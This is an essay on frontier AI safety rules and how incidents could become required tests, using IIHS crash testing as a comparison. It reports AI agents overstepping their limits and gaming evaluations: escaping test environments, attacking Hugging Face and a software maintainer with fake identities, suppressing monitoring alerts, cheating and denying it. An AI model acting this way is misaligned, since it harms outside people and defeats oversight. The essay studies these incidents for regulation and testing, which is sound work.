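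That year IIHS introduced a test for this kind of crash. A car hits a rigid barrier at 40 mph, and the barrier overlaps a quarter of the car's width on the driver's side. Engineers rate the car good, acceptable, marginal or poor based on how far the structure intrudes into the cabin, the forces on a dummy, and how well the belts and airbags control the dummy's movement.

At first, about 10 percent of the vehicles tested earned a good rating and 40 percent a poor one. By mid-2016, thirteen manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of these then earned a good rating. Almost every vehicle tested now does, according to IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023). That is a better result than NHTSA's ratings achieved with stability control and rear-view cameras.

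#### The side nobody tested

In 2016, IIHS engineers repeated the test on the passenger side of seven small SUVs that all had good driver-side ratings. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) gives the results.

| Vehicle | Passenger-side result | Structure compared with the driver's side |
|---|---|---|
| Hyundai Tucson | Good | Similar |
| Buick Encore | Acceptable | Virtually identical |
| Honda CR-V | Acceptable | Slightly more intrusion |
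| Mazda CX-5 | Acceptable | Much more intrusion |
| Subaru Forester | Marginal | Much more intrusion |
| Nissan Rogue | Marginal | 10 inches more intrusion; the pillar holding the door hinges tore off |
| Toyota RAV4 | Poor | 13 inches more intrusion; the door opened |

When engineers removed the bumper covers, only the Rogue and RAV4 looked different on the two sides. The Forester and CX-5 looked symmetrical, but their makers had probably strengthened the driver's side with a different material or slightly thicker metal. An inspector could not have found the weakness without crashing the car.

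Makers that fixed the driver's side first were not cheating. IIHS had encouraged this if it let them improve more vehicles quickly, since every car has a driver and the passenger seat is often empty. Still, more than 1,600 front-seat passengers died in frontal crashes in 2014.

The engineers also ran the older 40 percent test on the passenger side of two of the SUVs. Both did about as well as on the driver's side, even the RAV4, which had the worst result in the small-overlap test. IIHS's explanation was that countries that drive on the left run the older test on the other side of the car, while nobody else ran the small-overlap test. Two vehicles are a small sample, but the comparison supports the view that makers had strengthened the places they expected to be tested.

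IIHS could have chosen the side at random, so that makers would have had to protect both sides without IIHS crashing more cars. Mays reported in *Driver, Passenger May Not Get Same Crash Protection* that IIHS already did this in its roof-strength test and considered it for small overlap. Instead, IIHS introduced a separate passenger-side rating in 2017, which requires a second crash but gives buyers a result for each side.

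In the first official round, ten of 13 midsize cars earned a good passenger-side rating. The Volkswagen Jetta was acceptable, and the Volkswagen Passat and Chevrolet Malibu were marginal, according to Jalopnik's *The Toughest Car Crash Test Just Got Even Tougher*. An IIHS engineer said in The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Throws Another Hurdle at Automakers* (2017) that none had a serious structural weakness on that side and that improving airbags and belts was the most urgent remaining task. These were different vehicles from the SUVs, so the better results do not show how much makers had improved in a year.

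#### Whether fewer drivers died

In 2023, IIHS compared driver deaths in frontal crashes between 2012 and 2020 with the cars' driver-side ratings. Drivers of cars with a good rating were 12 percent less likely to die than drivers of cars with a poor one. The reduction was 11 percent for an acceptable rating and 5 percent for a marginal one.

US crash databases do not identify small-overlap crashes, so the study covered all frontal crashes. If small-overlap crashes caused about a quarter of the deaths and the stronger structures helped only in those, a 12 percent reduction overall would mean that deaths in small-overlap crashes fell by nearly half. That is a large effect for a structural change, and part of it may have another cause. Cars with good ratings are probably newer on average, and newer cars are more likely to have AEB. IIHS adjusted for vehicle type and weight and driver demographics,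 but this would not remove differences in vehicle age or AEB.

The risk of death fell with each step up in rating, which makes it more plausible that the structures helped. But cars rated acceptable already had almost all of the benefit. Either the last step up made little difference in real crashes, or the study could not measure its effect precisely.

IIHS did not estimate what the redesigns cost carmakers, so the number of lives saved per dollar is unknown. IIHS still runs the test on both sides of the car. The test no longer helps buyers choose between most new models, but a carmaker that left out the reinforcement to save money would risk a poor rating.

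## What must developers of frontier AI models test for now?

No European or American rule for frontier AI prescribes a test as exact as IIHS's 40 mph crash into a barrier. The most detailed rules list broad hazards, such as help with building biological weapons, and leave each developer to choose its own tests and decide what result is acceptable. Many of the duties are also new. In early December 2026, the laws of New York and Illinois had not yet taken effect, and six companies had until the end of the month to hire outside auditors, as they had promised the White House.

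A hazard in this sense is broader than a failure category. For example, the hazard of cyberattacks includes the failure category of AI agents that break out of a sealed test environment and attack an outside company. A developer could measure a model's hacking skill in great detail without ever checking whether the model stays inside the test environment.

### The European Union's four compulsory risks

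The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them for *systemic risk*, which is risk that comes specifically from the models' advanced capabilities and could cause widespread harm, for example to public health or security. The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out a procedure for meeting this requirement. Developers can follow the Code to show that they comply with the Act, though doing so is not conclusive evidence of compliance. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes the Code as a voluntary tool, and developers can comply in other ways.

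Developers that sign the Code must assess each model it covers for four risks:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm:** the model makes an attack or accident easier or more destructive.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offense:** the model enables large, sophisticated attacks, including on critical infrastructure.
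- **Harmful manipulation:** the model helps someone distort the beliefs or behavior of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

They also have to look for other risks, starting from five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. They list possible risks, analyze how each could arise, and decide which are systemic. In doing so, they must consider serious incidents and *near misses* (situations that could have become serious incidents) involving the model or similar ones, as well as relevant information from the EU's AI Office or its scientific panel.

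The Code suggests many possible systemic risks, including major accidents, damage to public mental health, and intimate images made without consent. But a risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to the most advanced capabilities. A developer could therefore argue that the Code doesn't cover a harm that older models cause just as easily.

For each risk, the developer writes scenarios, tests the model with state-of-the-art methods, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The methods range from sets of questions to *red-teaming*, in which testers attack the model's safeguards as an adversary would. The Code also requires open-ended testing for unexpected behavior, so it combines general testing with testing for listed hazards.

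The developer then compares the results with *risk tiers* that it has defined itself. In a hypothetical example, a model might reach the first cyber tier if it can find known security holes, the second if it can find new ones, and the third if it can break into a well-defended company without help. The developer must specify in advance which safeguards each tier requires. The tiers must be measurable, and they must include at least one that the model has not reached. If a model reached the third tier in this example, the developer would have to define a fourth.

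A developer may release the model only if it judges the risks acceptable by its own criteria, with a safety margin. This works like a duty to pass a test for which the developer sets the pass mark. It must justify its decision in a report to the AI Office, normally by the time the model goes on the market. The report must contain all relevant test results and, from each relevant test, at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. The AI Office can ask for more. Five samples are enough to show what a test looked like, but they can easily miss rare failures. If a model misbehaved in 2 percent of trials, there would be a 90 percent chance that none of the five samples showed it.

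Independent outside evaluators also take part in the testing, unless the developer can justify doing without them.

Some duties are lighter for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one the developer has already assessed. To qualify, the new model must score no higher on simple benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not materially raise the risk. This is a reasonable check for dangerous knowledge but a poor one for dangerous tendencies, because a less capable model can still be more inclined to deceive its users. The developer must also be unaware of any difference in the model's tendencies that could materially raise the risk, but it is unlikely to know of such a difference unless it has tested for it.

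### State laws that enforce developers' own promises

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The law mainly addresses *catastrophic risk*. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the full text in the AGORA database of AI laws, defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

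The definition covers only incidents in which the model gave expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded the control of its developer or user, or carried out certain acts without meaningful human oversight. Those acts are cyberattacks and anything that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

SB 53 does not require a particular test for any of these hazards. A large developer must publish a *frontier AI framework* that describes how it sets danger thresholds, assesses models against them, uses outside assessors and decides whether to release a model. By the time it releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. If a developer violates its own framework, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

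A developer must therefore run a test once it has promised to do so in its framework. If one company promises to test each new model's hacking ability and another promises only to "consider" cyber risk, the law holds the first to a much stricter standard. A developer can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as California's law and uses the same definition of catastrophic risk, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Its penalties are higher, at up to $3 million for repeat violations.

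The original RAISE Act was stricter. The text published by the New York State Senate required a safety protocol detailed enough for an outsider to easily check whether the developer had followed it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments she signed in March 2026 addressed this objection by bringing the act closer to California's law, which leaves most of the specifics to the developer.

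New York also dropped a requirement for outside audits after months of negotiation and heavy industry influence, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). Illinois then enacted the first state law requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, which was signed on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The framework and audit duties begin in January 2028, a year after the rest of the law takes effect (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

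The Illinois auditors will check whether a company complies with its own standards. They could fault a developer for skipping a test only if the developer had promised to run it.

### An accord without binding force

In September 2026, leading AI companies signed an accord with the White House. Semafor called it a "nonbinding accord", as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The signatories that met officials on December 3 and agreed on deadlines for four central goals of the accord were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

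The companies are to hire outside auditors by December 31. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that minimum control standards and board reviews are due in January 2027. The companies will therefore choose their auditors before agreeing on the standards. None of these goals concerns a particular hazard, and the standards may cover management procedures more than tests of models. The White House's executive order of June 2026 does single out one hazard, advanced cyber capabilities, but that testing is also voluntary for developers.

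### Two proposals in Congress

The FRONTIER Act would replace much of the state legislation. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The hazards it covers closely resemble those in California's law, but it adds cyber weapons to the weapons a model might help someone build.

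The bill would require the largest developers to hire an *independent verification organization*, a private body licensed by the Department of Commerce. The requirement would cover companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. The verifier would judge whether a developer's safeguards reduce a model's catastrophic risk enough that its expected benefits outweigh the risk that remains.

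That comparison is difficult because the harm might be a very unlikely epidemic and the benefit faster medical research, and two honest verifiers could weigh them differently. The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), does not provide a common scale. Each verifier would propose its own benchmarks and methods when it applied for a license. The department could revoke the license if models the verifier had approved turned out to be too risky, or if new technology made its methods obsolete.

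The bill would also give the Secretary of Commerce a power somewhat like the FAA's to suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. An order could last up to 45 days on a preliminary finding, or up to 90 days, renewable, on a full one. Ignoring an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Unlike an airworthiness directive, an order would require a danger on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, so a smaller fault would not qualify even if it were certain to recur.

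Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a larger role for the government in their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025. Under their bill, the Department of Energy would run an evaluation program, and developers of the most advanced systems would have to take part in order to deploy them.

The table compares the main rules and the House bill. Illinois has no separate entry because its law is much like California's, with the audit added.

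| Rule | Hazards listed | Who chose them | Does a reported incident add a test? | Duty to pass | Who runs the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Four, plus others the developer finds | The Code's drafters, then the developer | Not automatically, but it can force a new assessment | Yes, by the developer's own criteria | Developer, usually with outside evaluators |
| California SB 53 | Weapons, autonomous crimes and cyberattacks, evading control | Legislature | No | Only if the developer's framework includes one | Developer |
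| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | Legislature | No, but officials can recommend changes to the law | Same as California | Developer |
| White House accord | None in the goals with deadlines | Not applicable | No procedure announced | No | Not yet clear; outside auditors will monitor |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Similar to California | Congress | No, but officials would review framework rules yearly | No set result, but the government could suspend a model | Developer, with a licensed verifier checking the largest |

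### Which hazards have already caused incidents

The US safety standard for automatic braking followed decades of rear-end crashes, whereas the AI lists were written in anticipation of harm. SB 53's opening findings describe a "concern" that advanced systems "could have capabilities" for hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. The Code's preamble invokes the precautionary principle and tells developers to take account of where current trends are heading. Both documents date from 2025, before the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

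| Hazard | Basis for listing it |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Mainly forecasts |
| Cyberattacks by AI | Forecasts at first, then the July 2026 attack |
| Loss of control | Forecasts at first, then the July 2026 escape |
| Autonomous murder, assault or extortion | Mainly forecasts |
| Large-scale manipulation | Mainly forecasts |

The attack is evidence that forecasts can identify the right hazards before any incidents are on record. If legislators had waited for the first serious case, as road-safety regulators usually do, no list would have included cyberattacks or loss of control when it happened. But the lists did not prevent the attack, and the damage was far below the catastrophic level in the American definitions. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to Hugging Face, the intruders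 accessed five customer datasets.

The rules treat some harms with a longer record less strictly. People already use AI to make sexual images of others without consent, but the Code mentions this only as one example of what developers should consider. The American catastrophic-risk laws leave it out because it does not kill dozens of people or destroy property. Other laws may deal with such harms, but a developer can comply with the frontier rules without testing for them.

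### What happens after a developer reports an incident

An incident can lead to a new test only if a developer reports it, someone works out what went wrong, and other developers learn enough to reproduce it. Each set of rules has a gap in at least one of these steps.

California's gap is at the first step, the reporting of incidents. SB 53 requires developers to report a *critical safety incident* within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law covers four kinds of incident. Two are loss of control of a model and unauthorized access to its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), if either causes death or injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during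 a test designed to provoke it is exempt.

The Hugging Face attack does not appear to have injured anyone. Under this definition, it would probably count only if the agents had deceived OpenAI and shown that the catastrophic risk was higher. The FRONTIER Act would remove the injury condition, so developers would have to report any loss of control. Those reports could be as useful as the near misses were in the Ford investigation.

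California also publishes little about the incidents reported to it. Its Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymized summary every year, with the first due on January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. An incident later that January might not appear in a summary until 2028. The individual reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and an anonymized summary is unlikely to help another developer build a test. A separate state agency will recommend annual updates to the definitions that determine which models and companies the law covers, but its review does not include the list of hazards.

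New York has a somewhat better route. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), developers must report incidents within 72 hours, and members of the public can report them too. From January 2028, a new state office will publish a yearly summary that can include recommended changes to the act. The office can also write rules, including ones that require more information after an incident, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It could use these rules to find out what went wrong, but requiring developers to run a new kind of test might take another vote of the legislature.

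The EU Code connects incidents with testing most directly. Its reporting deadlines depend on the harm:

| Harm involving the model | Deadline for first report |
|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

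The developer later has to analyze the root cause, including the inputs that led to the model's behavior and any safeguards that failed. A tester would need those details to recreate the incident. If an incident or near miss materially undermines the developer's reasons for calling the model safe, the developer has to update its report to the AI Office and reassess the risk. It must also draw on background research when designing its evaluations, which can include databases of past incidents.

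This duty extends to incidents with *similar models*, including those of other companies. If one developer's agent used a stolen password to leave a test environment, a second developer with a comparable model would have to consider whether its own safety case still held, even if its agents had never done this. The Code can cover models that were built separately but have similar abilities and tendencies, unlike an airworthiness directive, which covers aircraft that share a design.

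However, the second developer has to know about the incident. The first company's report goes to the authorities, so its rivals depend on news coverage, published research or a warning from the AI Office. The second developer also decides how to respond. It might build a test around stolen passwords, or it might conclude that its existing tests are good enough and explain why. The Code has no step where the AI Office turns a reported failure into a standard test for all developers.

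### Fixed lists or developers' own choices

A fixed list keeps a developer from leaving out a hazard it would prefer not to measure. It also gives auditors something to check besides the company's own promises. But results are comparable only if the tests are also the same. IIHS could compare seven SUVs because it crashed them the same way. If two AI developers used different tests and thresholds, both could report a low cyber risk, and a reader would not know which model was safer.

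The case against mandatory targeted tests is largely that rules take too long to write. NHTSA took two and a half years to write its braking standard, and a cyber test written that slowly could be too easy by the time it became law. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes SB 53 as an attempt to start with structured transparency and gather evidence for later regulation, without freezing the technology. Developers also know their own models best and can change a test within days.

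A developer that knows its system well may still fail to test it thoroughly, as Boeing's incomplete analysis of MCAS showed. AI developers also have a conflict of interest, because they set the thresholds that can delay their own releases. Publishing a threshold helps only if outsiders can judge whether it is too lenient and see when the company loosens it.

The Code's approach to choosing hazards is a workable compromise. Every signatory has to cover four risks and search for more, so none can ignore the main dangers, and the list can grow without a new law. The Code is much less specific about how to test for each risk. Leaving the method open makes sense for a hazard that nobody has observed, because any exact test would be partly a guess. It is harder to defend once a failure has occurred and investigators know how to reproduce it.

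### Lawsuits as another source of pressure

A developer may also test for a known failure because it fears a lawsuit. On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's poor security practices. Foreseeability often matters in such cases because a company is easier to blame for a danger it had reason to expect. Once the first incident of a given kind is documented, every other developer has reason to expect that danger too.

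California is suing OpenAI under its Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, neither of which was written for AI. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices and developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. OpenAI responds that the lawsuit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It says it has strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports since the Hugging Face attack (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

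The direct penalties may be small. The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, so if a court treated each of 80 incidents as one violation by both, the total would be $400,000. A single failure to report an incident under SB 53 can cost more than twice that. But the state is also asking for a court to make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged violations and change its practices. Such an order could in principle require tests for the failure behind the attack, but it would bind only OpenAI and might come years after the incident.

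Lawsuits meant to encourage testing can also discourage it. Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's own disclosure that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts, and its research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. A cautious lawyer might conclude that a company should look for fewer problems, or publish less about those it finds. If a test is compulsory, the developer has to run it and report the result, even if the result could help a plaintiff. To reduce the fear of lawsuits, the Code does not treat a report of a serious incident as an admission of wrongdoing, but that would not stop an American court from considering the facts.

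The FRONTIER Act would block states from imposing new duties on developers about catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. It would preserve laws that apply to businesses in general, so a state could probably still bring a suit like California's.

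## How could an AI incident be turned into a required test?

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that evaluates frontier models, has already done most of what is needed to turn an incident into a required test. On July 28, 2026, it discovered that an AI agent it was testing had attacked a real software project. By September it had built a test for that behavior and run it on three OpenAI models, and by October it had results for eight models from two developers. But no law requires developers to run this test, and AISI published failure rates without a pass mark.

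### What happened in July 2026

AISI had set out to measure hacking skill by asking agents to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. It gave the agents internet access and switched off the filters that developers use to block hacking, so that it could see the most the models could do.

UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organizations outside the exercise. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

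In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI's security team discovered the actions after an alert about unusual network traffic, three days after they began.

The nine failures in 43 runs (21 percent) do not give a reliable failure rate because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts. AISI needed a controlled test to measure how often the model would fail without other agents' influence.

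AISI had better evidence than crash investigators usually get, because it had a transcript of what each agent did and of much of its written reasoning. But only the organization that runs a model has such transcripts, and it can overlook some of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the company's search of about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had reached the internet during hacking tests. The search found three break-ins to outside systems but missed some transcripts, and a fourth break-in turned up in August. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. A regulator could not have done this from public information, so it would need the power to demand transcripts.

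### Finding out which features mattered

AISI's report lists several likely contributors to the incident. The task was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made it look impossible to solve within the rules. The agents had open internet access, and nobody had told them to leave real people alone. Investigators can replay the incident and change one feature at a time to learn which of these a test should include, much as a driver assistance tester might switch off a parked fire truck's lights.

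Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, used a replay to examine a different explanation. Mythos 5 had called the people it targeted "personas", so it may have attacked them because it mistook them for characters in the exercise. The AISI team restarted the task from just before the model submitted the malicious code. They edited the summary of earlier work that agents rely on during long tasks, removing misleading words and adding up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real outsider or that the internet was real. The model then continued while another AI model imitated the websites and tools, so nothing reached the real internet.

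The team also asked Mythos 5 directly about the attack. With about four statements added, the model said more than half the time that attacking would harm a real person and was out of scope. But with all 16 statements added, it still continued the attack in every run. When the team also added a section saying "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in three of 25 runs.

Mistaken identity therefore does not explain the behavior well, whereas a direct prohibition made a large difference. A questionnaire would be a poor test, because Mythos 5 could give the right answer about an attack and carry it out anyway. Several other models showed the same gap between answers and actions, though its size depended on how the team worded the question.

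The replay does not show how much a nearly impossible challenge contributed, because the added statements were about the target and the internet, not the difficulty of the task. It also does not show whether a model would start an attack. Every model in the replay took over an attack that Mythos 5 had already planned, so the replay tested only whether a model would continue one.

### Does the Hugging Face attack belong in the same category?

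That same month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during another hacking evaluation. The independent evaluator METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation*, 2026). They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

A failure category of "escaping from a sealed test environment" would include the Hugging Face attack but not the AISI incident, because AISI had provided the internet connection itself and none of its agents tried to break out. A category of "attacking people or systems outside the assigned task" would include both, along with Anthropic's four break-ins. In those cases, Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Järviniemi and colleagues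 also cite incidents involving models from Meta and Google.

The agents' attention to scoring suggests a third category, cheating on tests. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five models in a separate set of AISI hacking tests cheated, and that most did not admit it when asked.

The broad category is the best basis for a required test, because the danger to outsiders is the same however the agent reached them. The scenarios should cover both connections that the tester provides and connections that the agent finds by accident. A separate test should check whether a sealed environment keeps agents in, because that depends partly on whoever built the environment.

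### From one attack to a hundred scenarios

A test that copied the July incident exactly would be easy to pass, because a developer could train its model to avoid that one kind of project. For *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) had an AI model write 100 different scenarios. Each was a hacking challenge with a stated target, and most began with a summary of failed attempts. Internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. In a typical run, the suggested next steps did not include attacking an outside project, and the model being tested came up with the idea itself.

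AISI ran the scenarios in a version of Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI model simulates the environment of the model under test, including websites and people. Small errors can reveal that the environment is simulated, so AISI gave the simulating model tools for details it tended to get wrong and let it go back and correct mistakes.

The instructions for writing the scenarios described situations likely to produce the behavior. A high failure rate on this test therefore does not show how often agents attack outsiders in ordinary work, just as the IIHS barrier test does not show how often cars crash.

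### Choosing a measure and a pass mark

AISI divided an attack into five stages: investigating an outside target, building and testing the attack, creating a fake identity, influencing a human reviewer and trying to deliver the malicious code. The first two stages affect nobody outside the exercise. The table shows how often eight models reached the last stage in the October study and, when they stopped earlier, the main reason found in their written reasoning.

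| Model | Runs that reached the last stage | Main reason for stopping short |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
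| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5 stopped mainly because it was blocked. A more skilled model with the same tendencies might have gone further. Opus 4.8 created a fake identity in 27 percent of runs, but its score is also hard to interpret because about three-quarters of its runs ended early when it reached the limit on how much text it could process. A required test could avoid some of these problems by counting a run as a failure once the model takes any action that affects an outsider, which here is creating the fake identity.

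A few runs can also mislead, because results vary from run to run. GPT-6 Astra reached the last stage in 29 percent of runs in the September study. At that rate, there is about an 18 percent chance that none of five runs would reach it. A car's braking varies too, but a tester can easily see whether the car has touched the dummy.

People may disagree about whether an AI agent's run was a failure. In the ten scenarios that had most often produced attacks in early testing, GPT-6 Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82 percent of runs. It always received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgment, and in 44 percent of runs it treated this as approval. A developer could blame the tester for sending a misleading reply, while the tester could point out that the model sometimes recognized the reply as automatic and went ahead anyway.

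Explicit instructions leave less room for argument. Souly and colleagues added a line to the same ten scenarios saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Runs with actions against outsiders fell from 26 of 50 to four of 49. A regulator could start with a strict pass mark for scenarios with a clear prohibition, and require developers only to report their results for the ambiguous ones.

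The pass mark needs a fixed limit as well as a requirement that each model do no worse than the one before it. GPT-6 Astra would have failed the comparison with its predecessor, because its rate was several times that of GPT-5.6 Sol. But a successor to Mythos 5 could pass that comparison while still attacking outsiders in half its runs.

### Repeating the test on new versions

Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026 and Mythos 5.1 on September 1. AISI published its study of Mythos 5 on October 23, and Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 seventeen days later. A car model stays on sale for years, so its test results remain useful for much longer than an AI model's. AI developers would have to repeat the test before each release.

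Anthropic made its own assessment of the AISI incident and has also tested for related behavior. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes one of its tests, which places models in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a sealed test environment) and counts how often they use credentials or files from outside it. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* gives results from another set of Anthropic simulations.

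| What the test counted | Mythos 5 | Newer models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI: runs that tried to deliver malicious code | 60% | Mythos 5.1: 0.3% |
| Anthropic: simulation runs with severely harmful actions | About 80% | Mythos 5.1: about 30% |
| Anthropic: weakened-sandbox scenarios in which the model used outside credentials or files | 39% | Mythos 5.2: 3.1%; Opus 5.5: 3.3% |

The newer models did better on all three tests, which is stronger evidence of improvement than any one test would be. But the results for Mythos 5.1 differ by a factor of about 100, because the tests used different situations and counted different things. A legal limit of 1 percent would mean very little unless the law also specified the test.

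The cause of the improvement is also disputed. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or greater awareness of being tested explains it. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as intended) in only 2 percent of AISI's runs, while the newer Claude models did this much more often.

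A rule would also have to say which version of a model the developer must test. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards, and that only approved organizations can use Mythos. AISI tested models with their hacking filters off, which shows what a model tends to do but not what the public version could do. Since companies also use models internally and give some customers fewer safeguards, a developer should test the model both with and without its filters.

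Finally, an outside tester needs timely access to the model. eWeek reports that Anthropic kept its then-latest model out of UK pre-release testing, although AISI had tested Mythos 5.1 by October. With a legal duty to repeat the test, access would not depend on the developer's cooperation.

### A different failure: chatbots that reinforce delusions or self-harm

The same steps can produce a test for a failure unrelated to hacking. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and three days later it began withdrawing the update. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning too focused on pleasing users. Besides flattering users, it endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

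OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that its usual tests had looked good and that the users who tried the update early seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and therefore no measurement to support their concern, so it released the update. A model that agrees with everyone can do well on general measures, particularly if one of them is user satisfaction.

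Sycophancy is most dangerous for someone who is losing touch with reality or thinking about suicide. OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that about 0.07 percent of its weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, a random sample of 1,000 users has about an even chance of including none of them. A tester therefore has to deliberately create conversations in which the user shows signs like these.

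*The Psychogenic Machine* (Au Yeung et al., 2025) turned incidents involving users' delusions into a test. It put eight models through 16 scripted conversations in which a user's delusion developed over twelve turns. The models offered a safety intervention, such as suggesting professional help, in only about a third of the turns that called for one, and they did worse when the signs of danger were implicit. Developers have also added tests of this general kind. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists user wellbeing among the company's standard safety evaluations. However, one developer's tests can't easily be compared with another's.

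#### A draft specification

The failure category could cover conversations in which a user shows signs of being at risk and the chatbot then confirms a delusion, or encourages or assists self-harm. Both harms can result from excessive agreement, but they need separate scores because a good response to one may not suit the other. The numbers below are illustrative, and a regulator would have to check them in a trial.

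| Part of the test | Draft requirement |
|---|---|
| Product | The chatbot as users receive it, including its standing instructions, filters and memory of earlier conversations |
| Risk scenarios | 30 on delusions and 30 on self-harm, written by clinicians from documented incidents; half with open signs of danger and half with implicit ones |
| Harmless scenarios | 20 in which the chatbot should respond normally |
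| Conversations | 40 turns each, with another AI model playing the user; ten runs per scenario |
| Severe failure | The chatbot encourages self-harm, gives a method, or urges a deluded user to act on the delusion |
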